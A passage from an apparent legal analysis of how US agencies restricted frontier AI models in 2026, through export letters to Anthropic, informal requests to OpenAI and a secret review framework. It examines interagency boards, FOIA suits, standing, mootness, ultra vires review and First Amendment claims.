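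The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel does hear appeals from outsiders on the narrower question of whether a document should stay secret. President Obama's Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets a member of the public ask an agency to declassify a particular document. If the agency refuses, and refuses again on an internal appeal, the requester can appeal to the panel. Its members are senior officials from State, Defense, Justice, the National Archives and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and a representative of the National Security Advisor. They can read the document, which the requester has never seen, and overrule the agency that classified it. Only the President can change their decision.

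Asking the panel for the test report behind a restriction would be an awkward way for a developer to get it. The executive order excludes information that is the subject of pending litigation, so the panel would probably reject a request from a developer already suing over the report. Declassification also makes a document available to everyone, while the developer needs to see the bypass privately to repair it. The panel could release the report with the bypass blacked out, but that would remove the most useful part. Even if the panel released the full report, the restriction would remain in force.

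The panel is more useful as a model for legislators than as a remedy for developers. A private person can start a case, which officials with security clearances then decide. Those officials can overrule one of their own agencies without showing the person the secret information. A board that reviews restrictions on AI models could work the same way.

### Kessler's testimony

The June letter did not go through any of these boards. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler confirmed this on 14 July, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his bureau's budget. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), he asked for more enforcement staff and did not mention the letter, but committee members raised it in their questions.

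Kessler said that no interagency review was required. For is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence, according to S&P Global. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of through rules that apply equally to everyone.

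Kessler's position on the ladder was well supported, because Executive Order 12981 covers licence applications and an is-informed letter comes before any application. In the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* (2018), Congress said that the administration of export controls should be consistent with the order's procedures, but only as a "sense of Congress", which is not binding. Kessler also had a practical point, since thirty days for recommendations is far too long if people are already using a dangerous bypass.

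His answer is weaker for the part of the letter that rested on § 4817, because that section of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, has its own interagency process. If the law requires that process before a letter goes out, skipping the licence process doesn't excuse skipping it.

The need for speed does not fully answer Jayapal either, because Commerce's own rules let several departments vote on an is-informed letter. When the End-User Review Committee decides to notify a company individually instead of amending the regulations, its chair prepares the letter and a deputy assistant secretary signs it. The rules allow up to 30 days for a vote, but four officials could hold an emergency vote in an afternoon.

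Other departments were involved in the June decision, but only informally. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass on 11 June, the day before the letter. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger of cyberattacks to the financial system. So the government may well have consulted widely, but it didn't have to collect a written recommendation from each department, with reasons and a legal basis, as it would have for a licence denial.

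The use of letters may grow. A November 2026 rule on advanced chips gave the bureau another power to impose a licence requirement by informing a company, in this case for chips bound for certain data centres, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed the control-list entry for model weights. Without that entry, the bureau is more likely to restrict the next model by sending a letter to its developer. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for a transparent, government-wide process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

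### Whether the agencies check one another

The case for boards is that departments have different goals and knowledge. The Pentagon asks whether an export would strengthen a foreign military, Energy looks for nuclear uses, and State considers relations with the country concerned. Commerce is supposed to bring up the economic cost. Kim writes that it may point out, in particular, that a foreign buyer could easily get a substitute elsewhere, so a denial would hurt the American exporter without protecting anyone.

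Anthropic made much the same argument about Fable when it said that other public models could find the same flaws. In an ordinary licence dispute, Commerce might have made that argument on Anthropic's behalf. But in June Commerce was imposing the restriction, and it is unclear which other department would have made the argument instead.

Kim offers some evidence that the checks work. She says the Operating Committee's chair sometimes went against the Pentagon when the facts or the regulations did not support its recommendation. But she was that chair, and she was writing against a proposal to let a single agency dominate the process. The decisions are secret, so outsiders cannot check her account.

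Departments don't always agree about AI developers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while Commerce had an agreement to test the company's models before release. But such disagreement can hurt a developer too. If Anthropic had applied for a licence in June, the departments reviewing the application would have included the Pentagon, which the company was suing. AI expertise is also thin among the agencies that vote. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's main AI testing centre, can attend the Operating Committee by invitation but has no vote.

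A more basic weakness is that the heads of all these departments work for the President, who also hears the last appeal. Once the White House has decided, a vote among his appointees is unlikely to go the other way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November chip rule, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the Bureau is not much of a check on either body.

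The Entity List may be another example. By July 2026 the committee had added no one to it since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Critics in both parties blamed trade diplomacy with Beijing, according to Legis1 (2026). If they are right, the departments all followed the President's trade policy despite having quite different views of China. But the committee's votes are not public, so the critics are inferring its motives from the lack of additions.

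Boards can also give too much weight to their most cautious member. Officials have to answer for approving a model that criminals then use in an attack, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when they block a safe one. The unanimity rule for leaving the Entity List adds to this bias toward caution. The rule makes sense for chips and copied weights, because a government can't call them back once they have gone abroad. The case for it is weaker for a model that users reach over the internet. Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos within hours of the June letter. If a board restored access to such a model by majority vote and turned out to be wrong, the government could have it switched off again, although it could not undo any attack in the meantime.

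## Requests, unpublished rules and other restrictions without a formal order

Anthropic could contest the June letter because it was a signed, dated document that stated its legal basis. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and as far as outsiders know, they sent no such document. OpenAI agreed, and most of its customers waited at least 12 days for the model. An appeal requires a decision to appeal against. A court also requires a plaintiff whom the decision harmed, and a ruling must still be able to remedy that harm. Requests and unpublished rules often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

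### Finality, standing and mootness

Under the APA, courts can generally review only final agency actions. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from Bennett v. Spear (1997), a final action must complete the agency's decision-making, which rules out drafts and preliminary views. It must also settle someone's rights or obligations, or have other legal consequences. The June letter met both conditions, because Anthropic risked penalties if it served a customer in Paris the next day.

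A phone call asking a company to wait probably fails the second condition. Bennett leaves some room for argument, though, because the document in that case was nominally advice from wildlife officials to another agency on how to run an irrigation project without harming endangered fish. The Court treated the advice as final because following it protected that agency from liability. No one has reported that OpenAI gained any legal protection by agreeing to wait.

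To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury or be about to suffer one, the defendant must have caused it, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it. Lost sales count as an injury. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by several states over federal directives on mail-in ballots. It held 6 to 3 that the disputed sections imposed no requirements or prohibitions on anyone "outside the executive branch", according to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026). The same reasoning would weaken a direct challenge to the President's June order on AI, because that order mostly instructs officials.

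The plaintiff must keep a stake in the outcome for as long as the case lasts. Once a court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief, the case is moot and the court must dismiss it, even if the restriction was plainly unlawful.

### Executive Order 14409 and the framework

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and its text is public. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems, and to work with developers on a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses the classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners"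 who get the model early. The 30 days run before release to those partners, so the public may wait considerably longer.

Section 3(c) disclaims any licensing requirement, so the order creates no new power to license models. But another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and Commerce used one of those against Anthropic ten days later. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't sue under the order alone if the director misapplied the threshold or the review overran.

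The framework is secret. A White House official said it was complete by the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

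Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from unnamed people whom officials or companies briefed. They told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. That would make a challenge harder, because it is unclear whose decision a court would treat as final.

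There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact cyber tests could arrange its work around them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that developers can already do this to stay under a threshold based on computing power. But this hardly explains why the public can't know who conducts a review or how long it lasts. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication in September, and points out that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller companies that didn't attend the preview may eventually have to comply with rules they have never read.

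The administration added public commitments in the autumn but did not publish the framework. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments cover the companies' oversight of themselves and don't specify when the government may ask a developer to delay a model.

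### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, more than a month before the framework was finished. It announced that it was starting, at the government's request, with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, collects these statements.

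The Guardian gave a stronger account, in which the government was "approving access customer by customer". The news site SAN repeated that report and said the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' approval before even a limited release.

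Evidence that emerged in October supports the Guardian's version, in which officials had to approve each customer and did not merely receive a list. In a public records lawsuit, the government listed 28 messages to AI laboratories that identified partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview. The government said it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director. It did not say which models the messages concerned, and some may be about Mythos, which Commerce partly released on 26 June.

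### Where OpenAI could have gone

OpenAI had no obvious way to appeal within the government. The Commerce Department's appeals procedure covers administrative actions by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the White House offices that made the request are not part of the bureau. The interagency boards deal with licence applications, and OpenAI had no licence to apply for.

OpenAI could have sued in a federal district court, but under the APA it would have had to show that the request was final action. The D.C. Circuit has generally held that practical pressure on a company is not enough without a change in its legal position. OpenAI might have done better with a claim directly under the Constitution, though it would still have had to identify a constitutional right that the officials had violated. In May 2026 Judge John Bates allowed such a claim over presidential records, although he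 doubted that the plaintiffs could identify final action by some of the agencies they had sued, according to Law & Crime's *Judge blocks Trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*.

OpenAI could also have declined the request and released the model. If the request was truly voluntary, the company would have faced no consequences. Otherwise, Commerce might have sent an is-informed letter. OpenAI would then have had an order to contest, but its model would have been switched off in the meantime.

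### When a request amounts to an order

The best legal argument for OpenAI comes from free speech cases. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission told a book distributor that certain titles were unsuitable for young people. It thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor withdrew the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court looked at how the scheme worked in practice and held it unconstitutional.

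The Court returned to the question in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, had told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. It asked whether a reasonable person could understand her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. Relevant facts include the official's authority and tone, whether she mentioned consequences, and whether the company took her words as a threat.

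OpenAI would have to establish three things. The first and easiest is that the officials had power over it. Lutnick could send OpenAI the kind of letter he had sent Anthropic. The White House offices could not send one, but the Rhode Island commission could not prosecute anyone either.

The second is that the request carried an implied threat. No one has reported an explicit threat from an official. But when officials approached OpenAI, Fable was still off the market for everyone. David Sacks says the June order came after Anthropic refused a request, and OpenAI would have had good reason to notice. The Center for American Progress calls the export order an implicit threat to all later frontier models. Kessler's July warning to developers who stay out of the voluntary review came too late to influence OpenAI's decision, but it would help the next developer make this argument.

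The third is that OpenAI complied because of the threat. Altman's statement shows that the request changed the company's plans, but not why OpenAI agreed. It may have feared an export order, wanted good relations with a large customer, or thought a short preview sensible. The Supreme Court was strict about a similar question in Murthy v. Missouri (2024). It held that social-media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing content. OpenAI could testify about its own motives, which the users in Murthy could not do for the platforms.

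Even if OpenAI proved all three, it would still have to show that releasing a model is protected speech. Bantam concerned books, and the NRA said Vullo had punished it for its political views. The officials in June seem to have been worried about cyberattacks. SAN reports that several legal experts doubt that model weights count as speech, and no court has decided the question. The answer might differ for a service like GPT-5.6, because its users receive text rather than weights.

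The government replies that companies cooperate because it suits them. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House describes its approach as working "hand-in-hand with American industry". Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models for government testing since 2024, long before the June letter. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours sharing models a few weeks before release because doing so needs no new law. Cooperation can also be quicker and less damaging. OpenAI kept some customers throughout its 12 days of restrictions, while Anthropic lost all of Fable's customers for 18 days. If judges treated every request as an order, officials might send formal letters instead.

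That is a good reason to let officials make requests, and Vullo itself allows them to persuade. It is less convincing when the official making the request has just imposed an order on a competitor. OpenAI's claim of coercion would probably have survived an early motion to dismiss if a court accepted that the release was speech, which looks harder to prove than the threat. OpenAI also had little time, because the restriction ended before most courts would have held a full hearing.

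### Legion's suit over the June order

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, was the first company to challenge the June export order in court. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. The order had cut off its software developers in Canada. Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. It asked the court to annul the order and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement.

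Legion argued that it could sue because it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That probably gave it standing. The order barred Anthropic from serving Legion's Canadian team without a licence, so the government had caused the injury even though Anthropic switched off the model. Annulling the order would probably have remedied the injury, since Anthropic wanted its customers back. Legion's complaint about its American staff was a little weaker, because the order did not cover US citizens.

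Customers can therefore contest some restrictions that the developer chooses to accept. In Bantam the publishers sued rather than the distributor, and in Vullo the NRA sued rather than Lloyd's. A customer left off the GPT-5.6 list would have had a harder time than Legion, since it would have had to prove that OpenAI, which was formally free to serve it, turned it away because of the government. Any customer also knows less than the developer about the model and the evidence against it. Legion faced a further obstacle because Congress has limited judicial review of export controls.

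Anthropic did not join Legion's suit. On the day it was filed, Anthropic referred reporters to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was negotiating with the department that could restore its models, and a lawsuit could have slowed the talks or put details of the bypass into a court file. It was also in litigation with the Pentagon. In October, after Anthropic lost one of its cases against the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, 17 former national security officials warned that the ruling let administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Developers depend on the same government for contracts, export licences and leniency in investigations, so a developer that wins in court may still lose some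 of these.

Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026) reported for Law360 that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July. No court ruled on whether using Fable from Canada is an export. A first voluntary dismissal normally leaves the plaintiff free to sue again, but Legion would need a new restriction to challenge.

### When a case survives withdrawal

Legion did not have to drop its case when the order ended. Under the voluntary cessation rule, a defendant that stops the disputed conduct usually cannot end the case unless it shows that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to start again. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the government took a man off the No Fly List and said it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his case could continue because the government had not ruled out relisting him for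 similar conduct in the future.

That precedent would have helped Legion, since Lutnick expressly reserved the power to bring back the licence requirement. The government could answer that it withdrew the order because Anthropic had trained a better filter, and that a new order would rest on new facts. Judges also tend to trust officials' claims to have changed course more than those of private defendants.

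Another exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The restriction must be too short for the courts to review in full, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face the same action again. Both June restrictions easily met the first condition, since the D.C. Circuit has often treated anything under two years as too short for full review. The second condition is harder for a customer, which would have to show that a future order would probably affect a model it uses. Anthropic could have met this condition more easily, because Commerce had threatened to restrict its models again.

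A claim for past financial losses also survives if the government withdraws the restriction, but the APA does not allow damages. The NRA sought damages from Vullo personally under a statute that covers state but not federal officials. But in 2025 an appeals court granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right.

The government has avoided a final ruling this way before. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. According to SAN, a federal judge ruled that code is speech, and an appeals panel later found the restrictions unconstitutional. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but regulators loosened the rules before it could decide. Bernstein got much of what he wanted, but AI developers still have no final appellate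 ruling on the point to cite.

### The suit to publish the framework

Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if an agency refuses. The refusal itself gives the requester standing, so they need not build or use models. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four federal bodies for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies taking part. By the end of the month, none had produced a document and two hadn't acknowledged the request, according to a court statement by the group's counsel, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026). The group sued on 1 September.

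Two weeks later it narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides in September. But on 30 October the government withheld everything it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages. The records are the seven-page framework dated 31 July, a draft executive order from May, and the 28 messages about trusted partners. Bot Mutiny reports that the government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal advice. The draft order was the only record the government listed on legal authority.

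The national security claim is questionable. In August The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, though that report may have been wrong. If officials classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it, the general order on classification required a senior official to direct the classification of that specific document. A judge can read the seven pages in private and order the release of any part that FOIA doesn't protect.

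Publication would give developers a text to challenge, though it would not lift a restriction. Under FOIA, an agency also may not harm someone by applying a rule that it should have published but didn't, unless that person had actual notice of it. A small laboratory that officials kept out of the August meeting could rely on that provision. The government would reply that a voluntary framework is not a rule it has to publish.

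Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withheld records by 6 November. Congress may get the framework sooner, because Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

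## Court challenges where Congress has limited review

Legion would have struggled to win even if Commerce had kept the June order in force. Congress has exempted export controls from the general law on suing federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that officials either flagrantly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

### The APA and the export exemption

Under the APA, a person or company harmed by a federal agency's final action can normally sue. The agency must produce its record, so the challenger learns what officials relied on. The court can suspend the action while it hears the case. It must set the action aside if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped a required procedure, violated the Constitution or decided arbitrarily.

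Almost none of this applies to export controls. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) (*Administrative procedure*, U.S. Code, current to March 2026), "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The subchapter contains Commerce's main export powers, including § 4817, and also authorizes the Export Administration Regulations. The exemption therefore covers both legal bases of Lutnick's letter. It does not cover § 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so a developer can still request documents and sue for them.

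Congress also left ordinary review in place for penalties. A company that Commerce fines for breaking the export rules gets a formal hearing and can then go to court under the APA. To contest the order this way, Anthropic would have had to keep serving its customers in Paris and wait for a fine, risking criminal prosecution because a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

Congress put a similar exemption in the Export Control Act of 1949 and repeated it in the 1979 Act, in nearly the same words as today's. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* prints the 1979 version. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted that the 1979 Act was the only major export control statute that exempted Commerce's actions from APA review.

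Defenders of limited review can point to the need for speed and secrecy, and to the President's role in foreign affairs. A chip exported during a lawsuit can't be recovered, and a judge who lifts a control might upset a deal with an ally. The Commerce Department also decides tens of thousands of licence applications a year, and many rejected applicants would sue if they could.

These are good reasons for caution about injunctions, but weaker reasons to bar judicial review entirely. Congress allows courts to review other security decisions that rest on classified evidence, such as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

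### Claims that Commerce exceeded its powers

Long before the APA, courts would stop an official who acted wholly outside their statutory power. These ultra vires claims survive § 4821, but the test is hard to meet. The leading export case is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx had paid $370,000 and then $500,000 to settle charges of carrying goods abroad without the required licences. It sued because Commerce held carriers liable even when they did not know a shipment was illegal.

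Under the court's test, FedEx had to show that Congress had not expressly barred all judicial review, that no other procedure existed for reviewing its claim, and that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". On appeal, nobody disputed the first two points. FedEx argued that the third requirement should be less demanding because Congress had withdrawn only review under the APA, not every kind of review. The D.C. Circuit refused because that would have restored much of the review Congress had removed. Ordinary mistakes of law or fact were not enough, and FedEx lost.

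Eleven days later, the same court applied the test to a company on the Entity List in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (D.C. Cir. 2022). Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce had listed it in 2020 for using the forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, which the company denies. Changji pointed out that the Act's provision on the list refers to a policy about weapons, terrorism, threatening military programmes and critical infrastructure. Congress had mentioned human rights elsewhere in the Act but not there.

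That argument would have been respectable under the APA. The D.C. Circuit rejected it under a catch-all clause, § 4813(a)(16), which lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the subchapter unless some law prohibits it. The court did not read Congress's silence on listing companies over human rights as a prohibition. It also gave Commerce extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs.

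Changji's second argument matters more to an AI developer. Commerce's own regulation requires it to have "specific and articulable facts" before listing anyone, and Changji said that Commerce had given none. The court doubted that breaking a regulation could ever support an ultra vires claim. In any case, it refused to examine the findings, because doing so would have amounted to APA review, and it denied the injunction. A developer could therefore lose even if it proved that the government's testers had exaggerated a bypass.

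The Supreme Court made these claims harder still in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), in which Texas and a local business, Fasken Land and Minerals, had challenged a federal licence to store nuclear waste in West Texas. The Court held, by 6 votes to 3, that an ultra vires claim can succeed only if the agency went wholly outside its powers and also broke a "specific prohibition" in a statute. The majority accused the plaintiffs of trying to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument" as an ultra vires claim. Borrowing a phrase from the D.C. Circuit, it called an ultra vires claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" (a long, desperate throw in American football). *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts thought the decision might narrow this kind of review.

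The majority also ruled out ultra vires review where Congress has provided an adequate route to court. Commerce might argue that the penalty procedure is such a route, but that argument would probably fail because the Supreme Court said in Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB (2010) that plaintiffs normally need not break a rule to test it.

Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) may give developers only limited help. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, finds this particularly worrying for agencies that depend on broad terms such as "national security", as the Bureau of Industry and Security does. But the Court based its decision on § 706 of the APA, one of the sections that § 4821 excludes. A judge may now be more willing to decide for herself what "export" means,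 but she would still have to find that Commerce's reading was flagrantly wrong. The deference that the D.C. Circuit gives on foreign affairs is also separate from the deference that Loper Bright ended.

### Why constitutional claims survive

Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution, and courts are reluctant to read such silence as barring constitutional claims. The main authority is Webster v. Doe (1988). The CIA had used a statute that let its Director dismiss anyone when he thought it advisable in the national interest to dismiss a technician who had told the agency he was gay. The Supreme Court held that the technician could not sue under the APA, because the statute gave judges no standard to apply, but that he could bring constitutional claims. Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar such claims. Courts require this because they prefer not to decide whether Congress may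 leave someone whose constitutional rights the government has violated without any court to hear the case.

The CIA objected that lawyers would go "rummaging around" in its affairs. The Supreme Court replied that the trial judge could control what each side had to disclose and balance the employee's need for proof against the agency's need for secrecy, a point that would matter in a case about a bypass. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not guarantee court review of every constitutional complaint.

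Export cases follow the same pattern. FedEx also made a due process claim, which the trial court rejected on the merits. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), which discussed Daniel Bernstein's suit over his encryption program, advised would-be exporters that a constitutional claim was almost their only way into court.

### The encryption cases

Bernstein had described his method in a scientific paper, in source code and in plain English instructions, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that officials had to approve his speech in advance. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after the speech.

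Judge Marilyn Patel agreed in August 1997 and barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, upheld her ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while the dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way of controlling a machine. The majority also objected that officials could refuse a licence on almost any ground of national security or foreign policy, without the safeguards that the Constitution requires of a censor. The President had no deadline for deciding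 a disputed application, the Under Secretary could take a "reasonable time" over an appeal, and applicants could not get judicial review of a refusal. Today's export procedure still has all of those features.

The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion on 30 September 1999 in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). Commerce loosened the rules in January 2000. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003 and told Bernstein to come back if the government made a concrete threat.

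Philip Karn, an engineer, had less success. The State Department allowed him to export a book on cryptography but not a disk containing the book's source code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed his challenge. The judge held that Congress had barred review of the decision to classify the disk as a munition. He also assumed that code could be speech, but held that the government was controlling what the code did, not the ideas in it, and that the control served an important interest in gathering foreign intelligence. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, without deciding the speech question.

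Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him in 1998 because he considered the code mostly functional. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati reversed in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though the government may have more room to regulate what the code does. It then sent the case back to the district court because the Commerce Department had changed the rules.

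Developers can therefore cite Junger to support the claim that source code is speech, but not to support striking down an export control. SAN notes that judges have accepted code as speech only when it resembles ordinary communication and its expressive value outweighs its function.

### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

The argument takes different forms for publishing a model's weights, for the model's answers and for users' access to those answers.

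The encryption cases help most when a developer publishes weights. Researchers download and study them and build on one another's versions, much as cryptographers do with code. If officials required a licence before publication, the developer could object, as Bernstein did, to their open-ended discretion. The opposing argument is that nobody writes weights to communicate anything. A training process produces billions of numbers that people can barely read, so weights look more like object code than source code, and the Bernstein majority expressly limited its ruling to source code. According to SAN, Rozenshtein sees no reason to protect the distribution of weights automatically, though he would treat academic papers and readable source code differently. That seems right for a file that most people download only to run. A claim based on publishing weights would have been of little use to Anthropic,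 which does not publish the weights of Fable or Mythos.

A hosted model's answers at least look like speech, because they are sentences that people read and the developer has shaped them by deciding how the model should respond. Groups supporting Anthropic made a related argument in the Pentagon case, calling it "classic compelled speech" to make Claude express ideas that Anthropic rejects. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social-media company's selection of other people's posts as expression. But someone at such a company decides which posts to favour, whereas nobody at Anthropic reads Fable's answer before the customer does. Justice Barrett questioned in Moody whether a company's choices still express anyone's views once it hands them over to an AI system. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to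 hold that a chatbot's words were speech. Developers also have a practical reason not to press this argument too far, because claiming every answer as their own speech will make it harder to disclaim responsibility for a harmful one.

The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, so a claim based on users' access avoids the question of who is speaking. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Florida judge allowed the chatbot's developer to rely on its users' rights. So Anthropic could have argued that the order stopped Americans from getting answers to lawful questions.

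A First Amendment challenge would be difficult because the government can interrupt access to a great deal of speech for reasons unrelated to its content. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened to close a platform with 170 million American users, because Congress feared that China would collect their data. The June order formally restricted only foreign persons, and those living abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. Commerce would argue that Anthropic, not the government, cut off the Americans, but that argument is not fully convincing because the company could not apply the order user by user.

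Even if a court accepted one of these arguments, the developer might lose. A court that thought Commerce was suppressing particular ideas would apply strict scrutiny, which few restrictions survive. If it thought Commerce was only trying to stop a capability, it would ask whether the order served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Karn lost under roughly that test. The June order would be vulnerable even under that test, because it also stopped people from asking for a recipe or a contract summary. Commerce would again answer that it could not trust the filters.

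Section 4821 could even help a developer. If the licence requirement is a prior restraint on speech, the lack of prompt judicial review is itself a defect, as the Bernstein majority held. The government would reply that courts require fewer safeguards when a licensing scheme is content-neutral.

### The claims available against the June letter

No court ruled on the letter, so the table and the assessments that follow are analysis.

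| Anthropic's claim | Government's likely answer | Remedy if the claim succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The order was arbitrary and unexplained (APA) | Section 4821 bars the claim | None, because the court could not hear it |
| Remote use of a model is not an export (ultra vires) | No statute clearly forbids Commerce's reading | Injunction against enforcing the order for ordinary users |
| Commerce skipped the process in § 4817 (ultra vires) | Interim controls can come first, and the regulation supports the order anyway | Injunction, if the regulation also fails as a basis |
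| The order went beyond Commerce's own regulations | That is not an ultra vires claim, and the court cannot examine the facts | Probably none |
| The order restricted speech | A hosted model is a tool, and the order targeted what it could do | Injunction, perhaps limited to users with First Amendment rights |
| The order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Amazon's report was an independent reason to act | Injunction |
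| Anthropic had no fair chance to respond (due process) | Officials had warned the company, and the danger was urgent | A new decision after proper notice |

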